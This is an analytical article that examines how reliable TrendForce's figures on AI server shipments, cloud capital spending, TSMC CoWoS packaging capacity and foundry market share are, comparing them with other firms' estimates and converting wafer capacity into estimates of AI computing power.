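The real increase in value was probably larger than 48%. In *Servers Market Insights* (2026), the research firm IDC puts the growth in revenue from all servers in 2025 at 78%, to $453.5 billion, and AI servers were the fastest-growing part of that market. IDC also underestimated the boom. The final figure was 24% higher than the forecast it published halfway through the year in *Worldwide Server Market Value Will Reach 366 billion in 2025* (2025).

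Unit counts don't always reflect growth in server spending. *Market Share*, a Gartner report by Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), found that worldwide server shipments fell 1.5% in the second quarter of 2025 while revenue rose 89.9%. For 2026, IDC expects about 12% more servers and 54% more revenue, and attributes most of the growth to richer configurations and higher component costs. The difference between these two causes matters because higher memory prices don't make a server compute any faster.

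TrendForce has also estimated computing power directly, for five American cloud providers. In June 2026 it expected AI server shipments to grow by more than 28%, according to EMSNow's *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs*. It expected the computing power these providers get from Nvidia's racks to grow by 56% for training AI models and 122% for running them. The two computing power rates differ because TrendForce measures training in 16-bit arithmetic and running in 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia has concentrated its improvements. The training rate is safer for comparing general computing power across chip generations.

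The same release puts the five companies' capacity for running models at just over 37 exaFLOPS in 2025 (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), which is almost certainly a thousand times too small. A single GB300 rack delivers 1.1 exaFLOPS on that measure, according to an Nvidia slide reproduced in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra AI Servers to Lead the AI Infrastructure Race*, so the five biggest customers would have had the equivalent of only 34 racks between them. A total of 37,000 exaFLOPS would be about 34,000 racks, which is close to what analysts expected Nvidia to ship.

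Electricity use shows the same pattern as the growth rates. TrendForce rated Nvidia's mainstream AI systems of 2024 at 60–80 kilowatts, evidently for a full rack of servers, and the GB200 NVL72 at 125–130 kilowatts. In May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast that AI servers would use more electricity in 2026 than all general-purpose servers, although they make up about a sixth of shipments. The five American providers' servers added 2.8 gigawatts to power consumption in 2023, and TrendForce expects them to add 18 gigawatts in 2026. That is more than six times as much, while yearly AI server shipments grew about 2.4 times.

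Nvidia's accounts, the obvious outside check on these figures, are not enough to determine how many servers there are. TrendForce notes that data centers bring in nearly 93% of Nvidia's revenue, but data center revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips. Estimating the number of servers from it also requires the price per chip and the number of chips per server, and both are uncertain.

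### Other firms count far more

Lee's *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute (MIC) forecasts 5.4 million AI servers in 2027, up 17.8% from 2026. That implies about 4.6 million in 2026, 64% more than TrendForce's figures give. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts 4.65 million in 2027. TrendForce's 2026 count would have to grow 66% in one year to reach that.

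MIC and TrendForce roughly agree on the total number of servers. MIC's forecast of 18.6 million in 2027, up 12.4%, implies about 16.5 million in 2026. If TrendForce's 2.8 million AI servers are 17% of the market, its total is also about 16.5 million. They therefore disagree about which servers to call AI servers, or how to count them. IDC uses another definition, treating a server as non-accelerated if the buyer installs the AI chip after purchase.

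Much of the gap may come from ASICs. TrendForce's shares for 2026 imply about 780,000 ASIC servers and 1.95 million GPU servers, while DIGITIMES's chip forecasts for that year imply about 7.2 million ASICs and 8.5 million GPUs. Dividing chips by servers gives about four GPUs per GPU server, which is reasonable, but more than nine ASICs per ASIC server. Google's TPU servers hold about four chips each in DIGITIMES's own figures for 2027. TrendForce either counts ASIC machines in larger units or estimates far fewer of these chips. Counting DIGITIMES's ASICs at four per server would add about a million machines to TrendForce's 2026 total, more than half of the gap with MIC.

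### Have ASICs overtaken GPUs?

In October 2025, TrendForce wrote that "ASIC shipments are expected to surpass those of GPUs" as American and Chinese companies deployed more of their own chips by 2026. Less than three months later, it forecast that ASIC servers would make up 27.8% of 2026 shipments and GPU servers 69.7%.

The October sentence doesn't hold for chips either. DIGITIMES's figures put ASICs at about 46% of high-end AI chips in 2026, and DIGITIMES expects them to overtake GPUs for the first time in 2027, with 15.3 million of 26 million chips. TrendForce probably meant that ASIC shipments would *grow* faster than GPU shipments, which is what it forecast in January.

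By TrendForce's count, the split between ASIC and GPU servers has barely changed in two years. It put ASIC servers at 26% of the market in 2024 and GPU servers at about 71%. Google was the only cloud provider building more ASIC servers than GPU servers, according to EMSNow's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026*, while GPUs made up nearly 60% of Amazon's AI servers. DIGITIMES expects Google's TPU servers alone to exceed 40% of all AI servers in 2027, ahead of Nvidia's. If that happens, TrendForce will have to raise its ASIC share sharply or explain why its count is so different.

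Nvidia's share also depends on which servers TrendForce counts. In July 2024, TrendForce put it at nearly 90% of GPU servers but about 64% of servers with any kind of AI chip. Either figure could appear in a headline as "Nvidia's share of AI servers".

### Spending forecasts that follow the companies

TrendForce's forecasts of cloud providers' capital spending have moved much more than its server counts.

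| Published | Companies | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | over $520bn |
| Late 2025 | 8 | over $600bn |
| February 2026 | 8 | over $710bn |
| May 2026 | 9 | about $830bn |
| August 2026 | 9 | over $886.7bn |

The first two figures come from TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) and I-Connect007's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026*. TrendForce added ByteDance as the ninth company, so the dollar totals before and after aren't strictly comparable. Growth rates mostly avoid this problem. In October 2025 TrendForce expected spending to rise about 24% in 2026, from $420 billion to $520 billion, and by August 2026 it expected a 90% rise.

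TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments only from over 20% to nearly 31% in the same period. Most of the extra money therefore pays for more powerful machines, buildings and memory rather than more servers. TrendForce expects memory to take 47% of the total in 2026. It reported that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to rising component costs. An analyst who used last year's prices to convert the new spending forecast into computing power would greatly overestimate the result.

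These forecasts are also less independent than they look, because they largely record what companies announced. TrendForce raised its total in May because Microsoft, Google and Meta had just raised their own plans. It raised the forecast again in October, and a report listed on its *AI Server / Data Center* page now puts memory's share in 2027 at "60%+", which is less precise than August's 68%.

For 2027, TrendForce's total of about $1.3 trillion is higher than the $1.17 trillion in DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026). Five American companies account for nearly 90% of TrendForce's 2026 total, and 90% of its 2027 total is $1.17 trillion, so the two forecasts may agree if DIGITIMES left out the Chinese companies.

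## What do its packaging and foundry figures say about AI computing power?

Packaging capacity can be used to estimate the supply of AI chips without settling the disagreement over what counts as an AI server. Almost every leading AI chip uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, so the number of wafers TSMC can package roughly limits how many of these chips the world can make. TrendForce's 2023 forecast of that capacity was far too low, and researchers who estimate AI's computing power and electricity use rely little on the firm's figures.

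### Why packaging was the bottleneck

The CoWoS process connects an AI chip to its HBM through an interposer, a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC cuts the interposers from wafers 300 millimeters across, so analysts count capacity in wafers. The main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on this process, according to *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a paper on AI's energy use.

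When demand for AI chips jumped in 2023, TSMC had plenty of capacity to make the chips but none to spare for packaging them. Its production lines for the H100's generation were running below 70% of capacity because PC and phone sales were weak, and Nvidia had no trouble getting more wafers, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. TSMC told investors that year that it could hardly meet all its customers' needs for CoWoS packaging, and that it expected some relief toward the end of 2024. At the end of 2024, it was still reporting that demand exceeded supply.

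### The record since 2023

In mid-2023, TrendForce forecast that TSMC's capacity would reach 12,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and that advanced packaging capacity would grow 30–40% in 2024, according to TechPowerUp's copy of the press release, *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips*. If TSMC's capacity grew at that rate, it would reach about 16,000. DIGITIMES expected 11,000 and then about 20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*.

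Later figures on TrendForce's site often come from other outlets. *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (TrendForce News, 2024) relayed estimates from the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ. *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) and *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), also from TrendForce News, relayed figures from Economic Daily News. The table lists these figures alongside a target reported by IDC's Zeng in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (2026) and the year-end ranges that the research group Epoch AI compiled from several industry sources.

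| Published | Whose figure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | TrendForce's own | 12,000 | about 16,000 (implied) | | |
| 2023 | DIGITIMES | 11,000 | about 20,000 | | |
| August 2024 | DIGITIMES | | | over 65,000 | |
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ, relayed | | 35,000–40,000 | 80,000 | up to 140,000–150,000 |
| January 2025 | Economic Daily News, relayed | | | 75,000 | |
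| March 2026 | TSMC target, reported by Zeng | | | | 125,000 |
| June 2026 | Economic Daily News, relayed | | | | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, compiled | 13,000–16,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 90,000–110,000 |

TrendForce's forecast was only slightly low for the end of 2023, but it was less than half the later figures for the end of 2024. It implies about 170,000 wafers for all of 2024, while the analysts de Vries-Gao cites put that year's capacity at 327,400. An estimate of AI chip output based on the forecast would therefore have been about half as high as one based on the analysts' figure.

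Other firms made the same mistake. The research firm Creative Strategies admits in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* that it first expected 25,000–30,000 wafers a month in 2025 and later raised that forecast to more than 80,000.

TSMC gives growth rates for its capacity but doesn't publish the capacity in wafers. In October 2024 it told investors that CoWoS capacity would more than double that year, and it planned to double it again in 2025. The figures TrendForce relayed for those years roughly fit that growth, although MoneyDJ's 80,000 for 2025 was probably somewhat high.

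TSMC's long-range growth forecasts have also risen. In January 2025, Economic Daily News quoted a TSMC vice president as expecting growth of over 50% a year from 2022 to 2026, or about fivefold in total. By May 2026, according to TrendForce News, TSMC was forecasting more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold. Neither forecast can be used to determine whether 100,000 or 140,000 is the better figure for 2026, because TSMC gives only minimum growth rates and no starting number.

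TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026) reports that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, that TSMC plans to expand capacity by over 60% by 2027, and that the shortage of this kind of packaging will begin to ease slightly by then. The release doesn't give the starting point for the 60%. If it is the end of 2025, capacity would reach at least 104,000–120,000 wafers a month by 2027, which is no more than Economic Daily News expects for 2026. If it is the end of 2026, capacity could reach anywhere from 144,000 to 224,000 wafers a month.

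Some totals also include companies other than TSMC. Economic Daily News adds 50,000–60,000 wafers a month from TSMC's packaging partners, which brings the industry total close to 200,000. Comparing that total with an earlier TSMC-only figure would overstate growth, because part of the increase comes from counting more companies.

### From wafers to computing power

A calculation for 2026 shows how much these differences matter, assuming TSMC uses all its CoWoS capacity for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip.

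The first factor is the number of wafers. Analysts usually quote year-end capacity, so a year's output is estimated from the average of the starting and finishing levels. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, capacity rises from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, an average of 85,000 a month or 1.02 million for the year.

Next comes the number of packages on each wafer. De Vries-Gao quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate of 14 Blackwell chips, against 29 of the smaller Hopper chips, the generation before. Some packages fail. Epoch AI puts the yield at 95–99% for the older version of CoWoS and a little lower for the version that Blackwell uses, so 95% is a reasonable round number:

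1.02 million wafers × 14 packages × 0.95 ≈ 13.6 million chips

The last factor is chip speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic for the B200 and about 1 × 10¹⁵ for the H100. The year's chips would therefore equal about 34 million H100s. The low case below uses the bottom of Epoch's ranges, and the high case ends the year at the 140,000 that TrendForce News relayed.

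| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month, end of 2025 | 65,000 | 70,000 | 75,000 |
| Wafers a month, end of 2026 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| Wafers in 2026 | 930,000 | 1,020,000 | 1,290,000 |
| Chips | 12.4 million | 13.6 million | 17.2 million |
| Operations a second | 3.1 × 10²² | 3.4 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²² |
| H100 equivalents | 31 million | 34 million | 43 million |

The choice of capacity estimate thus changes the result by almost 40%. The common shortcut of multiplying the year-end figure of 140,000 by twelve gives too high a total, 1.68 million wafers, which is 30% more than the high case.

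The number of packages per wafer matters even more. De Vries-Gao assumed only seven Blackwell chips per wafer for 2024 because Nvidia was struggling with yields. Using seven instead of fourteen would halve every result in the table. Fourteen is the better assumption for 2026, since Epoch AI reports that a design change had fixed the yield problem by late 2024. But later chips have larger packages, so fewer will fit on each wafer.

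The chip counts look plausible, since DIGITIMES' forecasts for 2026 imply about 15.7 million high-end AI chips, which is within the range above. The estimate of computing power is probably too high, because many of those chips are slower than a B200 and TSMC's lines don't run at full capacity all year. Dean forecast chips with the computing power of 25 million H100s for 2026.

### Has the limit moved to the chips themselves?

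The calculation works only while packaging is the scarcest input, and that may no longer be true. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 84% in the fourth. Their share of the HBM supply rose to 97% over the same period, so memory had become the tighter limit.

This doesn't necessarily contradict TrendForce's claim that CoWoS remained in short supply. The remaining 16% includes chips by companies that Epoch doesn't track, and one version of CoWoS can be scarce while another has spare capacity.

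By 2026 the chips themselves were scarce as well. TrendForce's April release describes the largest technology companies as fighting over 3 nm production, the manufacturing generation that the newest AI chips use. AI chips were moving to 3 nm from the older 4 nm process while high-end phone and PC processors were still using 3 nm capacity. Samsung and Intel lag behind TSMC, and chip designers commit to a process one to three years ahead, so customers can't easily switch manufacturers. TrendForce adds that Nvidia reserved wafers, packaging and materials early, while Google's late start on some components held back its growth.

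SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reaches a similar conclusion in more detail. It estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's much lower estimate, that the four AI chip designers used about 10% of advanced wafers in 2025, is not directly comparable. It includes the 5 nm family, which phones and PCs also use heavily, and leaves out the CPUs and networking chips that SemiAnalysis counts.

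Capacity plans also suggest that packaging will grow faster than 3 nm wafer output. Zeng reports a TSMC target of 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, about 24% above the output that Epoch estimates for late 2025. The CoWoS target of 125,000 is at least two-thirds above its level at the end of 2025. If packaging grows that much faster, AI chip output will depend increasingly on how many 3 nm wafers TSMC diverts from phones and PCs.

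TrendForce expects 3 nm capacity to overtake 5 nm and 4 nm combined by the end of 2026, which looks ambitious. Epoch estimates TSMC's late-2025 output at 400,000 wafers a quarter at 3 nm and 576,000 at 5 nm and 4 nm combined. TSMC's target of 165,000 wafers a month would raise 3 nm output to only 495,000 a quarter, so it would have to exceed that target or convert older lines.

### What TSMC's 72.5% measures

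TrendForce's best-known figures on chip manufacturing come from its quarterly ranking of the ten largest foundries by revenue. Most of these companies publish accounts, so the figures are more reliable than those for packaging capacity. Samsung is the main exception, because it reports its foundry together with other businesses. TrendForce estimates the foundry's revenue, excluding System LSI, Samsung's chip design arm (TrendForce, *Strong AI Demand and Early Consumer Electronics Inventory Build*, 2026).

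The latest ranking is TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), published on 9 September. The table compares its figure for TSMC's share with Counterpoint Research's.

| Quarter | Revenue of the ten largest | TSMC's revenue | TSMC's share, TrendForce | TSMC's share, Counterpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q25 | $45.1bn | $33.1bn | 71.0% | 72% |
| 4Q25 | $46.3bn | $33.7bn | 70.4% | 72% |
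| 1Q26 | $47.95bn | $35.9bn | 72% | 73% |
| 2Q26 | $53.49bn | $40.2bn | 72.5% | 73% |
| 3Q26 | | | | 75% |

TrendForce published its ranking for the third quarter of 2025 on 12 December 2025, so the ranking for the third quarter of 2026 is probably due soon. TSMC's share was already rising before the period covered by the table. TrendForce put it at 58% in the third quarter of 2023, according to TechPowerUp. *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports TrendForce's figures for later years as 64.4% for 2024 and 69.9% for 2025.

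TSMC's share is of the whole foundry market, but the headline revenue covers only ten foundries. Those ten make up about 97% of the market, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Dividing TSMC's revenue by the headline total would give 75% for the second quarter. A 20% error in the estimate for Samsung would move TSMC's share by less than one percentage point.

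The market labels are a poor guide to what each firm counts. Counterpoint calls its market "pure-foundry", and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) describes TrendForce's as "pure-play", a term for companies that only make chips for others. Yet both markets include Samsung, which also makes its own chips. In the second quarter, Counterpoint gave Samsung a 6.9% share and TrendForce gave it 5.9%, perhaps partly because Counterpoint has included work for Samsung's own chip designers. Counterpoint also gave TSMC a higher share, so its figures must be lower elsewhere, mainly for the smaller foundries.

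IDC's definition makes a much bigger difference. Zeng expects TSMC to have 44% of "Foundry 2.0" in 2026, a market of more than $360 billion. Foundry 2.0 also includes packaging and testing firms, makers of the photomasks used to print chips, and companies such as Intel that manufacture their own non-memory chips. At 44%, TSMC would earn about $158 billion. The same revenue would be 71% of TrendForce's market, if that market stayed at its second-quarter size for a year. IDC and TrendForce therefore roughly agree about TSMC's revenue but define the market differently.

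None of these shares measures AI computing power. TSMC's revenue includes sales of iPhone processors. According to TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives 4Q25 Global Top 10 Foundries Revenue Up 2.6% QoQ* (2026), that revenue rose 2% in the fourth quarter of 2025 although TSMC shipped slightly fewer wafers, because phone makers bought more of its expensive 3 nm wafers. Advanced packaging brought in only 7–9% of TSMC's revenue in late 2024, although it limited the supply of AI chips. In 2025 TSMC's revenue grew 36%, while its CoWoS capacity nearly doubled.

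### Who uses these figures?

Epoch AI makes the most direct use of TrendForce, though still a small one, in *AI Chip Components*, its dataset on the supply of AI chips. Epoch first estimates how many chips each company sold, largely from financial accounts, and then works out how much packaging, memory and wafer capacity those chips needed. It uses the CoWoS estimates only at the end, to calculate what share of the supply each company used. If those estimates were too high, the calculated shares would be too low, but the chip counts would stay the same.

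In its detailed method, Epoch cites TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki for one of four year-end capacity figures, the 65,000–75,000 for 2025. The top of that range matches the figure that TrendForce News took from Economic Daily News, so even this may be a newspaper's estimate. Epoch also checks its HBM results against TrendForce's. TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of the HBM bought in 2025 at 68% by value, and Epoch puts it at 69%. The two differ more on AMD, at 10% and 7%.

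Epoch handles uncertainty by giving most inputs a range, repeating the calculation with random values from those ranges, and reporting the median with a 90% interval. The ranges can't capture every error, because Epoch also has to assume that capacity grows smoothly between year-ends. Estimates of Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 give some idea of the remaining uncertainty. Epoch's estimate is 187,000 wafers, JP Morgan's is 192,000, and de Vries-Gao's is about 158,000.

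Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* used planned growth in packaging plants to examine how long AI training could keep expanding. According to The Decoder, it found that packaging and HBM would limit chip production, but manufacturers could still make the equivalent of 100 million H100s for AI training by 2030.

Dean forecast, without mentioning TrendForce, that the world would have a total stock of 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. The forecast was written for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean started from TSMC's announced plan to expand packaging by 1.6 times a year, judged that doubling was more likely, and then cut the rate to 1.65 because packaging would become more difficult. Multiplying this by 1.35 for more efficient chips gives growth of about 2.2 times a year in the production of computing power.

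The assumption about packaging has held up fairly well. By Epoch's figures, average CoWoS capacity roughly doubled in 2025. In 2026 it grows by a factor of about 1.6 using Epoch's midpoints, or almost doubles if TSMC reaches 140,000. Dean calls the production forecast "uncertain but informed" but gives single numbers without ranges, so a reader can't tell how large an error would make it wrong.

De Vries-Gao relies much more heavily on packaging estimates, because the whole calculation starts from wafers. De Vries-Gao multiplies analysts' CoWoS figures by Nvidia's and AMD's shares and by the chips per wafer, then by each chip's power rating. After adding the rest of each server and the cooling, he estimates that AI systems made in 2023 and 2024 could draw 5.3–9.4 gigawatts in 2025. Over a year that would be 46–82 terawatt-hours, or 11–20% of what all data centers used in 2024. The lower figure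 covers only Nvidia and AMD, while the upper one assumes that other companies' chips use as much power per packaging wafer, which he could not check.

De Vries-Gao warns that analysts' estimates may be biased and rest on private models, and therefore compares them with TSMC's statements to investors. De Vries-Gao also tests how the result changes with each assumption. The paper lists only one TrendForce reference, a TrendForce News article on how long data center GPUs last. It supports the assumption that AI hardware runs at 60–70% of its capacity, which cuts the estimated power use by about a third. The 60–70% figure probably didn't come from TrendForce's own analysts.
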